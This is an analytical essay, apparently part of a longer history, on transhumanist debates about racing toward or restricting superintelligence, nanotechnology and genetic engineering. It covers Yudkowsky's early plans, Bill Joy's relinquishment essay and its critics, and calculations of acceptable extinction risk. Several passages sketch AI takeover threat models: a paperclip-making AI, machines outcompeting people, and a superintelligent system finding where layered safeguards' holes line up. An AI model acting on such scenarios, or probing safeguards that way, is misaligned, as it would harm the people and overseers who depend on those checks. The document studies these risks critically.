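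During this discussion, he posted *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), in which he admitted that large parts of his 1996 essay were wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for their atoms, since efficiency might require it.

Yudkowsky wrote that his commitment to the Singularity would hardly change if the probabilities of these dark outcomes were anywhere between 0% and 90%. He asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater, and why people should put off a choice that some generation would eventually have to face. A good reason to wait is that a later generation might know more about how to choose. By Pearl Buck's account, Compton thought slavery under the Nazis preferable to a small risk of extinction, but Yudkowsky, at 18, was ready to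 accept a large risk for the sake of an unknown mind.

### "One guy with a basement lab"

Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he thought the alternative was worse. In January 1999 he told the list that active shields were a "pipe dream", that whoever struck first with nanotechnology would have the advantage, and that humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI". He wrote that making the AI sane was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things.

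Billy Brown, a computer engineer, was less gloomy. He wrote that people at the Foresight Institute had put a lot of thought into preventing gray goo, and that even a nuclear war would set industry back by only a couple of decades. He still wanted to help with the AI, but he was more cautious about it than Yudkowsky, who led the project. Brown wanted the AI to have "a decent chance of being sane" if a truck hit Yudkowsky halfway through.

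That July, Brown asked the list what could wipe out a civilization that had already spread to several solar systems. The question came out of an argument about the "Great Filter", Hanson's name for whatever keeps life from visibly filling the galaxy. Robert Bradbury thought that even a civilization on a single planet would survive if it was close to having nanotechnology and kept up minimal defences. Eugene Leitl thought that gray goo or a "malignant Singularity" might wipe people out, but pointed out that the goo or the Singularity would still exist afterwards.

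Yudkowsky (1999) replied on July 28 with a more general argument. He wrote that every advance in technology had helped attackers more than defenders and made it cheaper to destroy the world. If the trend continued, "eventually one guy with a basement lab can blow up the planet", and nobody could do anything about it. Bostrom made the same point 20 years later with his "easy nukes" example.

Brown answered the next day that this was an accident of the times. He argued that nuclear weapons are so dangerous because everyone lives on one small planet, and biological weapons because people cannot yet improve their immune systems. Space settlement and genetic engineering would reverse the trend within a century, and mature nanotechnology would probably favour the defender. The hard part would be surviving until then. In November Yudkowsky conceded that defence seemed to be getting easier than attack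 in software.

Yudkowsky's "every advance" was too strong, because vaccines and clean water have helped defenders enormously. The two hardly disagreed about the near future, since both expected a period with terrible weapons and no protection. But Yudkowsky's argument also counts against his own plan, because a few programmers writing an AI that improves itself until nobody can stop it closely resemble one guy with a basement lab.

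### The Plan to Singularity

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky published a long strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He estimated when each technology would arrive at the current pace if none of the others came first. Nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by about 2010. AI would take until 2020, and copying human minds into computers until 2040. AI would therefore arrive after nanotechnology unless somebody sped it up by ten years or more, so he set a target of 2005 to 2010 for AI. He thought humanity was in no position to be "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get".

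The plan needed about $100,000 to get started, along with rich supporters in Silicon Valley, volunteers to work on free software, and supercomputer makers who either believed in the project or would "turn a blind eye". Yudkowsky wanted to oppose attempts to regulate AI and to evade any that succeeded, if necessary by moving to Australia or China. He thought that perhaps the project should finish without ever becoming a public issue, if it could.

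Yudkowsky thought the engineers should decide, rather than a government, a vote of the whole planet or the institute's board, on which he expected to sit. He feared that if people treated it as a political question, somebody would ask "Who gave us the power to decide the fate of humanity". Somebody should have asked that, because calling the decision an engineering matter didn't make it one. The scientists at Asilomar had made the same mistake, but the stakes here were far higher.

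Yudkowsky was more deeply inconsistent about concentrated power. He distrusted it so much that he wanted the staff to be able to walk out with the code, yet his goal was "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", which would have been the greatest concentration of power in history. He could want both only because he expected the transhuman to be good.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set one moral condition for supporters, that they must be willing to share everyone else's fate. They could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, as long as they accepted that it would exterminate them too. Accepting this condition shows sincerity and rules out developers who plan to escape alone, but it does not amount to consent from the six billion other people then alive.

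### The premise that failed

Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence could save people who were dying, and that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone if it came first. He thought a small group could build a self-improving AI in time, and that governments would only get in the way. He also believed that once the AI was intelligent enough, it would do what was right.

He later gave up the last of these, and the conclusion did not follow from the rest. The plan's method for comparing actions was to multiply the probability of each outcome by its value. In an invented example, racing gives AI an 80% chance of arriving before nanotechnology, going slower gives it a 50% chance, and everyone dies if nanotechnology arrives first. A hastily built superintelligence has a 20% chance of being safe, and a carefully built one has a 60% chance.

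| | AI comes first | Good outcome if every superintelligence does right | Good outcome if that depends on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Go slower | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Racing is clearly better if intelligence guarantees goodness. If it doesn't, going slower is nearly twice as good, even against a deadly rival technology. That technology never arrived, so with these numbers the choice would have been between 20% and 60%. The danger that justified the hurry was reasonable to fear but turned out not to exist, as with the German bomb.

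The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began work in July 2000. Yudkowsky soon dropped the free-software plan in favour of a small private team, because he now thought a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had expected. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI*, which the institute published in 2001, argued that builders would have to design benevolence into an AI, and that the AI should treat its goals as possibly mistaken and let its programmers correct them. Five years earlier he had warned against tampering with a superintelligence's goals.

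Yudkowsky was still changing his mind when he revised his principles in April 2001. "There was a point where I was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical", he wrote. He still thought this was "probably true", but he now considered it "unknown" whether being super-ethical would mean anything like kindness. He added that things had become "a bit more complicated" with the invention of Friendly AI.

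Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument about how goals relate to intelligence, not because of an accident or experiment. No AI of the time could do anything alarming. In 1996 he had assumed that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discard unjustified goals and search for a justified one. But a mind does that only if it cares about justification, and somebody has to build that in. A chess program can become the best player in the world without ever evaluating whether it should play chess, because making it stronger only improves its moves.

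In autobiographical essays he published in 2008, Yudkowsky recalled that he first began designing an AI's morality as a precaution, in case there turned out to be no objective morality for it to discover. Working on the details taught him how much would have to go right, and he came to think that his earlier plan could have killed everyone if it had succeeded.

Yudkowsky's mature position appears in a list of propositions that the economist Bryan Caplan, who is sceptical of his fears, answered one by one (Caplan 2016). Yudkowsky holds that intelligence can serve almost any goal and that AIs "are not automatically nice". He rejects moral internalism, the view that whoever recognizes the right thing to do is thereby motivated to do it. His example of the danger is an AI that uses people's atoms to make paperclips, much like the AI Bostrom imagined with a mathematical problem to solve. Caplan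 agreed that AIs are not automatically nice.

This argument shows that a superintelligence won't automatically be good, but it doesn't show that disaster is likely. Builders who know what they are doing might still make a good one. The claim that they almost certainly won't know needs separate evidence about how people build AI. But the argument immediately made Yudkowsky's other beliefs frightening. He still expected an AI to shoot past human level very quickly, which had been good news in 1998. Now that he no longer assumed the AI would be good, the same prediction meant that its builders would have to get it right the first time.

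The institute's aim changed along with Yudkowsky's views. By the time he, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion". It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky's warnings reached several people who went on to found AI companies.

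### Delay also kills

Most of the Extropians did not follow Yudkowsky, and they had better reasons than optimism. About two thirds of the 150,000 people who die each day die of causes related to ageing. If AI could bring a cure forward by ten years, it would save more than 300 million lives. Regulators get credit for caution when they delay a dangerous technology, but people don't blame the delay for the deaths that an earlier cure would have prevented. So anyone who proposes a pause ought to say how many people would die because of it and why it would still be justified.

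The Extropians also asked who would enforce a halt. Stopping AI everywhere would take an authority able to inspect every serious computing project in the world and punish anyone who refused. Chislenko had lived under a government with powers of that kind. Even a well-meaning authority could do harm, because if it misjudged the technology, its mistake would bind everyone and nobody would be free to show that it was wrong. The Extropians thought that if many groups tried different things, some would find the safe approach and others would learn from the failures. Max More later developed this thinking into the "proactionary principle", partly in answer to Bill Joy.

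These are strong arguments about nearly every technology, and the history of medicine mostly supports them. They fail when one group's mistake can kill everyone, because nobody is left to learn from it and the unilateralist's curse gets worse with every group that can act. This is why the 1998 disagreement between More and Yudkowsky mattered so much. If More was right that AI improves step by step past human level, there will be failures small enough to learn from and the Extropian approach could work, but if Yudkowsky was right, there might be only one failure.

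### The reunion of 2026

In January 2026 More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met again for an online debate, along with Natasha Vita-More, another prominent figure on the old list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), which is openly pro-AI, describes the same people discussing the same questions as in the late 1990s.

Max More's views had changed least. He stressed the danger of not having advanced AI, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI could help. Yudkowsky had almost completely reversed his position, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with today's methods, everyone will die. He now also considers Friendly AI a failed project. In 2001 he had imagined programmers deliberately designing an AI's goals, whereas companies now train large language models whose inner workings, he said, nobody can properly inspect.

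The others preferred what they called the "Swiss cheese" approach, which uses several layers of safeguards, each with holes in different places. Five layers that each miss one failure in ten would together miss only one in 100,000, provided that they miss different things. This is a sensible way to guard against accidents, but it is much less reassuring against a system intelligent enough to look for the places where the holes line up, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky. The others also wanted a "technological immune system" to limit the damage from misuse, much as Brown had hoped in 1999. Another proposal was for people to enhance their own brains to keep pace with the machines, but Yudkowsky was sceptical.

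Mindplex mostly presents these ideas as the shared view of the other participants, so it is hard to tell how far Sandberg agrees with More. He has spent much of his career on extinction risk, including the work with Ord on how calculations of tiny risks can be wrong. He and Yudkowsky each thought they might have invented the paperclip example. Vita-More treated disagreement as normal, telling the others, "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades", and "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer thought this was a good reason to stop expecting total alignment from machines. But the four can disagree safely because none is powerful enough to override the rest, and a superintelligence would be.

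The widest gap was over control. In 2000 Yudkowsky had been ready to move to another country to escape regulation. In 2026 he proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and he would call the result a success if humanity survived, even if there were a conventional war. This is the kind of central power that the Extropians organized against. He can argue that it would be narrower than the universal policing Drexler feared for nanotechnology, because the largest AI systems need big buildings that use a lot of power and can't be hidden in a basement. That defence weakens if computers and training methods keep improving, since a dangerous system might one day need far less hardware. Inspectors would then have to search smaller and smaller places, which would strengthen More's objection.

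## Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research, and the transhumanist replies

In the spring of 2000, while Yudkowsky was planning to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, *Wired* published a long essay by Bill Joy urging scientists to give up some of the research that might lead to one. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and had written much of an influential version of the Unix operating system. Markoff (2000) called him "an unlikely prophet" in a news report on the essay.

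Joy asked for relinquishment, which means giving up a technology or a line of research because it is too dangerous. Relinquishment can be broad, covering a whole field such as nanotechnology, or narrow, covering only particular uses such as machines that copy themselves in the wild. Joy's critics took him to mean the broad kind, though some were willing to accept the narrow kind.

### Joy's argument

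In the autumn of 1998, Joy met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him say that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage about people depending on machines so heavily that turning them off would be suicide. The passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage and felt he had to answer it.

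In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) groups genetic engineering and nanotechnology with robotics, by which he mainly means intelligent machines. All three can produce things that copy themselves. They also require knowledge rather than rare materials or large facilities, so individuals and small groups could use them to kill on a scale that only states had managed before. Joy calls this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing all three for profit, in small steps that each made sense, so there was no single project for a government to stop.

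He also thought there was little time. Physicists had once persuaded him that nanotechnology might never work, but in 1999 a friend told him that molecule-sized electronic components were now practical. Joy concluded that by 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed enough to build an intelligent robot. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years".

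Joy saw relinquishment as the only option left after he rejected two others. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and those who left might still face the danger. Drexler's active shields might attack the biosphere, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and Joy doubted that anyone could build defences against any of the three technologies in time.

Joy's argument conflates two dangers. The first is that a few people could kill everyone with a plague or replicators. The second is that intelligent machines could gradually take over, either because people come to depend on them or because robots outcompete people for energy and materials, as Moravec predicted. Inspectors searching for secret laboratories might prevent the first, but they could not stop a takeover by machines that companies sell openly and customers want to buy.

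In the essay, Joy cites other people's estimates of the risk rather than giving his own. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction at 30% or more, and Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil added that people had always accused him of being an optimist, yet his figure is compatible with a risk of almost 50%. Four years later, Joy put the chance of a "civilization-changing event" in the double digits, perhaps as high as 50%, according to the New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004). That category is much broader than extinction and would include a very bad pandemic.

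### How Joy wanted to enforce it

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral, unconditional decision to give up biological weapons. The weapons were hard to develop but would be easy for others to copy, so the country was safer if nobody developed them. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

Joy wanted inspections of the new technologies like those for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new legal protection for their trade secrets before they would let inspectors in. Scientists would take an oath like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they would suffer greatly for doing so. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

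The Register (2000) thought the inspection scheme was not very practical, and the history of the 1972 treaty supports that view. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and in 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections. Joy himself wrote that checking on a ban is as hard as telling forbidden work from legitimate work. By that standard, genetic engineering is close to the worst case, because a laboratory making a vaccine and one making a weapon may use the same equipment and germs.

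Joy never listed the research he wanted to stop. He wrote of "the technologies that are too dangerous" and "certain kinds of knowledge", which could mean a few experiments or three whole fields. This vagueness made the essay easier to agree with but hard to put into practice.

By 2004 Joy had a more specific proposal, that companies doing research their peers considered risky should have to insure themselves against catastrophe. Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year, and few laboratories would continue at that price. The premium would make developers pay for risks that now fall on everyone else. But insurance works only if someone survives to make a claim, and insurers would first have to agree on the odds. Joy also wanted scientific guilds with the power to limit access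 to dangerous ideas.

### Kurzweil: give up less

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's premises and said he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought these technologies were impossible. But he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology, for example, was where the trend to make everything smaller was leading, through a great many projects with different aims. He also argued that the benefits and the dangers came from the same knowledge, quoting Kaczynski with approval on this point, and that any country that gave up the technologies would be committing "economic suicide".

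His main practical argument was that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. In a 2005 book, he added that enforcing such a ban would take a totalitarian state (reported in Verdoux, 2009, *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*).

The argument that a ban would drive research underground is stronger for some technologies than for others. By 2000 many people already knew how to do genetic engineering and could have continued in secret after a ban. But nobody knew how to build a molecular assembler, and finding out would have taken decades of expensive research by people who published their results and learned from each other. A secret group would have had to do most of that work alone, so driving a young field underground might come close to stopping it.

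Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Developers would follow the Foresight Institute's guideline against machines that can copy themselves in nature. They would also use Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a machine holds no instructions for copying itself and has to get them from a secure central server. Kurzweil admitted that the broadcast architecture cannot work for ordinary living things, because every cell carries its own instructions.

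He expected defences to deal with whatever got through, and found the history of computer viruses reassuring. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he put the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefits of computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone by saying that people would respond far more vigorously to something that did.

Defenders would probably make the effort, but effort does not always make up for lost time. Programmers learned to stop computer viruses through thousands of attacks, none of which destroyed the network, and a software fix costs almost nothing to copy, whereas a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Kurzweil's programme also included regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so it would restrict freedom too. Narrow relinquishment has the advantage of giving the police much less to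 look for.

### More: relinquishment would fail, and would be wrong

Max More replied in May 2000 with the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He was irritated that Joy had frightened the public without reading the work of people who had spent years on these dangers, and he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

More argued that giving up the research was unworkable because six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies that promised great benefits and military power. Governments had not even stopped the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. Like Drexler, he thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible countries and leave the technologies to "those full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He thought open societies should instead speed up the research and develop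 protections along the way.

Max More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they give up little by believing and might gain eternal life. Relinquishment looks like an equally good bet only if it requires little sacrifice and is likely to work. He thought it would require a great sacrifice and that its chance of success was "practically zero".

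Leaving the costs aside, a simple inequality shows how likely success would have to be. Let q be the chance that everyone complies, B the risk of extinction that this would remove, and H the risk that a partial ban would add. Attempting a ban makes extinction less likely only if

q × B > (1 − q) × H.

If full compliance would remove 20 percentage points of risk and a partial ban would add 5, attempting a worldwide ban reduces expected risk only if q, the chance of full compliance, is above 20%. If a partial ban would add only 1 point, a 5% chance is enough. More's argument therefore depends on H, the risk a partial ban adds, being large as well as q being small, and he says much less about H. A partial ban disarms careful countries, but it also means fewer laboratories that could have an accident and less published research for others to copy. If the main danger is an accident, a partial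 ban may reduce risk, which would make H negative, and even a failed attempt at a worldwide ban would then help. More's argument is strongest when the main danger is a hostile government with its own scientists.

More's moral objection was that delay kills people. Implants were already restoring hearing and sight, and he expected the technologies Joy feared to cure many diseases and eventually ageing, which he called the "serial extinction of humanity". Joy had written that people should not pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction. More is right that people die because of delay, but death from ageing differs from extinction. When people die one at a time, their children and everything they have built continue, whereas extinction ends that too. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" considers how much this difference should count against the lives lost to delay.

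Joy and More also had different goals. In his Extropy Institute reply, More wrote that he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate", and that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival. On the Extropian list, M. E. Smith had predicted that many members would reject the essay because Joy thought the end of humanity could and should be prevented. More may rank progress above safety in his own life, but he did not explain what would entitle him to make that choice for the other six billion people, or how much extra risk he would accept on their behalf.

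### Bostrom: change the order

Bostrom agreed with Joy about the danger but, like More, opposed a ban. He wrote in his 2002 paper on existential risks that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom (2003) wrote for the World Transhumanist Association, calls any figure below 20% "unduly optimistic". He described both figures as partly or wholly subjective, and they cover more than extinction. Still, newcomers read in the movement's own introduction that the technologies it promoted might well destroy humanity. The FAQ cites a 2002 experiment in which researchers built the polio virus from its published genetic sequence and injected it into mice, which became paralysed and died.

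In a direct reply to Joy, the FAQ argues that a worldwide ban was unrealistic and might increase the danger by delaying protective technologies and weakening the countries that obeyed it. It adds that the poorest people may be more willing to accept risks for better lives.

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that a single breach of a ban on replicators could be fatal. A ban on chemicals that destroy ozone, by contrast, succeeds if it stops most production, because the ozone layer can still recover even while a few factories go on making them. He thought a technology with large commercial potential probably couldn't be prevented, but that people could influence when it arrived and what arrived before it. He therefore favoured differential technological development, which changes the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, for instance, it would mean spending more on vaccines, antiviral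 drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as much as possible.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how quickly they arrive. Suppose a weapon arrives eight years before the defence against it, and each year in between carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%.

| Change | Unprotected period | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years | 34% |
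| Both arrive ten years later | 8 years | 34% |
| All research goes at half speed | 16 years | 56% |
| Weapon three years later, defence two years earlier | 3 years | 14% |

A general slowdown can therefore make things worse, unless governments use the extra time to reduce the yearly danger.

It is hard to know which technologies belong in which group. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this problem in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He asks how anyone could judge future technologies when people still can't say whether cars were on balance a good thing. This is too pessimistic about extreme cases such as vaccines and anthrax, which people can tell apart without a theory of progress. But the problem is real in less clear cases. The scientists who made bird flu more contagious, for example, sincerely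 regarded their work as protective.

Someone would also have to enforce any slowdown. Bostrom imagines that one laboratory has built an assembler, others are close behind, and designs for dangerous replicators are already on the internet. Governments would then have to limit how people use assemblers until defences were ready, and monitor everyone who had one. If a country refused to join, the others would try persuasion first and finally force. They should use no more force than necessary, and might compensate the country's people afterwards. These controls would be temporary and would limit uses rather than abolish a field, but at the critical moment they would be about as coercive as anything Joy proposed.

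Bostrom also recommended developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, because superintelligence could help design defences against replicators, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Yudkowsky had used a similar argument to justify racing. Bostrom concluded more mildly that superintelligence was "especially worth promoting" if its designers could make it friendly to humans.

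### Two principles and a 1% chance of extinction

In 2004 More proposed a general rule for such decisions, the proactionary principle, after discussions at an Extropy Institute conference. He meant it to replace the precautionary principle, versions of which appear in many environmental treaties. Under the version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, people should take precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity must prove it is safe. The weaker version in the Rio Declaration of 1992 applies only to serious or irreversible damage and asks only for cost-effective measures.

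In *The Proactionary Principle*, More objects that advocates of precaution assume the worst about a new technology and the best about doing without it. Banning a pesticide, for example, may cause more deaths than the pesticide would. He thinks consistent precaution would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. His own principle puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It requires people to count the benefits lost to restrictions and to treat natural and technological risks alike, and it allows restrictions only when a possible harm has "both significant probability and severity".

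To test each principle on a hard case, suppose a technology would probably cure most diseases but has a 1% chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that is 80 million expected deaths.

The Wingspread version clearly calls for restricting the technology. But it would call for much the same if the chance were one in a billion, so it doesn't take the size of the risk into account. The Rio version leaves the original question open, because someone still has to work out whether stopping the technology is cost-effective.

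The proactionary principle also leaves the question open. The harm is severe, but More doesn't say whether 1% is a "significant" probability. If it isn't, the technology goes ahead; if it is, the next step is to compare the options, and his criteria conflict. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a revised version, prioritises known threats over hypothetical ones and immediate threats over distant ones, which favours curing diseases. It also prioritises irreversible harms over temporary ones, which favours preventing extinction. It assigns no weights to these criteria and recommends whichever measure has the highest expected value, which can't be calculated without deciding how bad extinction is.

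Bostrom's paper contains a third rule, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning one that avoids existential disaster. Applying it means comparing the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. If the technology offers only cures and wealth, the best choice under Maxipok is to wait until the 1% risk has been reduced. If the technology would also remove a separate 2% risk of extinction, for instance by stopping any pandemic, building it makes humanity safer.

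| Rule | Only cures and wealth | Also removes a 2% risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary (Wingspread) | Restrict | Restrict |
| Precautionary (Rio) | Depends on the value of survival | Probably go ahead |
| Proactionary | Depends on what "significant" means | Probably go ahead |
| Maxipok | Wait | Go ahead |

Maxipok gives a clear answer because it puts survival ahead of almost everything else. Someone who cares mainly about people now dying of disease could reasonably reject it, and Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb.

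A 1% existential risk is still large, because such risks accumulate. A civilization that accepted 69 technologies, each with a 1% chance of destroying it, would have a 0.99^69 chance of surviving them all, or slightly under 50%. People applying the proactionary principle judge each technology separately, so they could approve all 69. A sensible limit would have to apply to the combined risk.

### Verdoux: the safest unsafe passage

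More and Kurzweil both relied on the idea that technology has made life better. The philosopher Philippe Verdoux rejects this idea but still reaches a transhumanist conclusion. He argues that farming made most people's health worse for thousands of years. He thinks Kurzweil's comparison with the short, hungry lives of a few centuries ago proves little, because Europeans of that period may have been among the unhealthiest people in history. He also argues that technology creates many of the problems it solves. A defence against gray goo, for example, would leave people roughly as safe as they were before anyone could make gray goo.

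Verdoux grants that transhumanist technologies make self-destruction more likely, but argues that the alternatives are worse. Broad relinquishment would fail because the knowledge and equipment for genetic engineering are already widespread, as they were for brewing during Prohibition. Using the technologies on the world but not on people, as the political theorist Francis Fukuyama proposed, would leave the dangerous uses in place. Going back to hunting and gathering would kill most of the world's population. Verdoux concludes that transhumanism is "the safest unsafe passage" into the future, and that it might also reduce the risk because people with enhanced intelligence would be better at managing the dangers.

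Verdoux's argument by elimination works only if his list of options is complete, but he never tests the most plausible rival, which is to continue with most technology and ban only the few most dangerous parts. He mentions Kurzweil's version of this policy, narrow relinquishment, only in a note. Most of his objections to a broad ban don't apply to it. His hope for enhancement is also uncertain, because greater intelligence would help people who design weapons too.

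His evidence that the danger is rising is weaker than he suggests. He counts 23 categories of existential risk in Bostrom's paper, against one or two before 1945, but the number of categories is a poor measure of the total risk. He also compares President Kennedy's estimate of a 33% to 50% chance of nuclear war in 1962 with later estimates of a 25% to 50% chance that humanity will die out or destroy itself. These figures cover different disasters over different periods, and they do not rise even if taken at face value.

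Verdoux showed that the case for continuing research does not depend on an optimistic view of history. Even someone who regrets that a technology was invented may think it safer to keep developing it than to try to stop, because other people already know how it works.

### What later experience shows

Much of the dispute was about facts, and some of them are now settled, more than 25 years later. Joy expected assemblers by 2020, but none had been built by then. Computers kept improving, but mainly through ordinary silicon chips. His prediction of machines with human-level abilities by 2030 has held up far better, at least for mental work. Max More, by contrast, underestimated biology and AI. In 2000 he called genetic engineering an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and AI, and remarked that AI seemed to move further away with every step forward. Biology and AI are now the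 two fields that cause the most concern.

The evidence on small groups is mixed. The polio experiment showed that scientists could make a virus from its published sequence, without a sample, as Joy had feared. But making a working weapon has taken more than published information. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory, with years of training and access to the bacteria. The case supports Joy's fear of individuals more than his claim that they would need "knowledge alone".

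Bans have worked better than More expected, though only narrow ones have been tested. Since he wrote, only North Korea has joined the nuclear powers. Biologists have kept to several moratoria they set themselves. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, which nearly everyone in the field considered unacceptable, and a court sent him to prison. The rule against such editing had restrained almost everyone able to do it, and it survived one breach. With a replicator or a mirror bacterium, one breach might cause a disaster. No government has tried to give up all of genetics, nanotechnology or robotics, so nobody knows whether the work would have gone underground.

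The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test of Kurzweil's belief in rapid defence. Scientists designed vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators approved the first ones in under a year, much faster than for any earlier vaccine. By then more than a million people had died. The vaccines later saved millions of lives, and a broad ban on genetic engineering would probably have prevented the fastest of them, which supports Kurzweil's and More's argument. But a defence that takes eleven months would come too late against a much deadlier virus that spread as fast.

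Of Joy's three technologies, AI has come closest to his timetable, and for now it would be the easiest to inspect. The most advanced AI systems need the huge data centres that Yudkowsky's treaty would police, and specialized chips that very few companies can make. Joy had expected none of the three to need large facilities or rare materials, so he thought inspection would have to reach into every laboratory and network.

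## Calculating how much extinction risk would be worth taking

Bill Joy and Max More disagreed about whether the lives a technology could save would justify a risk of extinction, but neither calculated how large a risk would be justified. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones later tried to. Both imagine a single planner who controls the technology and has no rivals. The risk this planner should accept ranges from almost none to 97%, depending on the assumptions.

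Much of the difference between estimates of acceptable extinction risk comes from which people they include. The person-affecting view includes only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever the planner chooses, so the loss from extinction is that about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. The impersonal view also includes people who will exist only if humanity survives, and there could be vastly more of them.

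### Ten million years for one percentage point

On the impersonal view, delay at first looks extremely harmful. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates the lives lost by delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars, so if 10 billion people could live around each one, 10^23 people could be alive at once. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so if each person lived for a century, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

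That sounds like an argument for the greatest possible haste. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay technology only by years or decades. Suppose a civilization has a probability p of surviving and, if it survives, flourishes for T years that are all equally good. The planner can raise p by one percentage point by delaying everything for d years. The delay is worthwhile if

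(p + 0.01) × (T − d) > p × T.

If T is a billion years and the delay raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, d can be up to 10 million years. If the delay raises that chance from 50% to 51%, d can be almost 20 million years. The number of lives lost per second makes no difference, because it multiplies both sides. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian's priority "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

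This result depends on giving the distant future full weight. If the planner discounts future value by a constant 1% a year, the step from 99% to 100% justifies only about one year of delay. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting, as Bostrom notes, but governments and economists routinely use it. The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, ten years of waiting adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the gain. In practice, those dangers would limit a sensible delay much sooner than the loss of unused starlight would.

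The same paper discusses the person-affecting view in a less famous passage. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy a future in space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease. But Bostrom thought it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that radical life extension would arrive in time for some living people, and those people could benefit enormously. Because they would have to stay alive until the technology arrived, a planner who cares only about existing people should emphasize speed, and balance the risk of their dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Bostrom quantified this trade-off 23 years later.

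### Growth at 1% a year

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with gains in consumption instead of lifespan. In its model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use AI. If humanity survives, people keep the standard of living they have reached.

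To compare money with lives, Jones uses the value that Americans appear to put on a year of life, about $250,000. That is roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Call this multiple v. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10%, which is worth a tenth of a year's consumption. It also carries a 1% chance of losing something worth v years' consumption. The planner should continue as long as

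0.01 × v < 0.1,

which means until v reaches 10. More generally, the planner stops when v equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How quickly it rises depends on how much extra consumption matters to them. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 adds as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. Then v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when the logarithm is 4, which means people are about 55 times richer. At 10% growth that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction.

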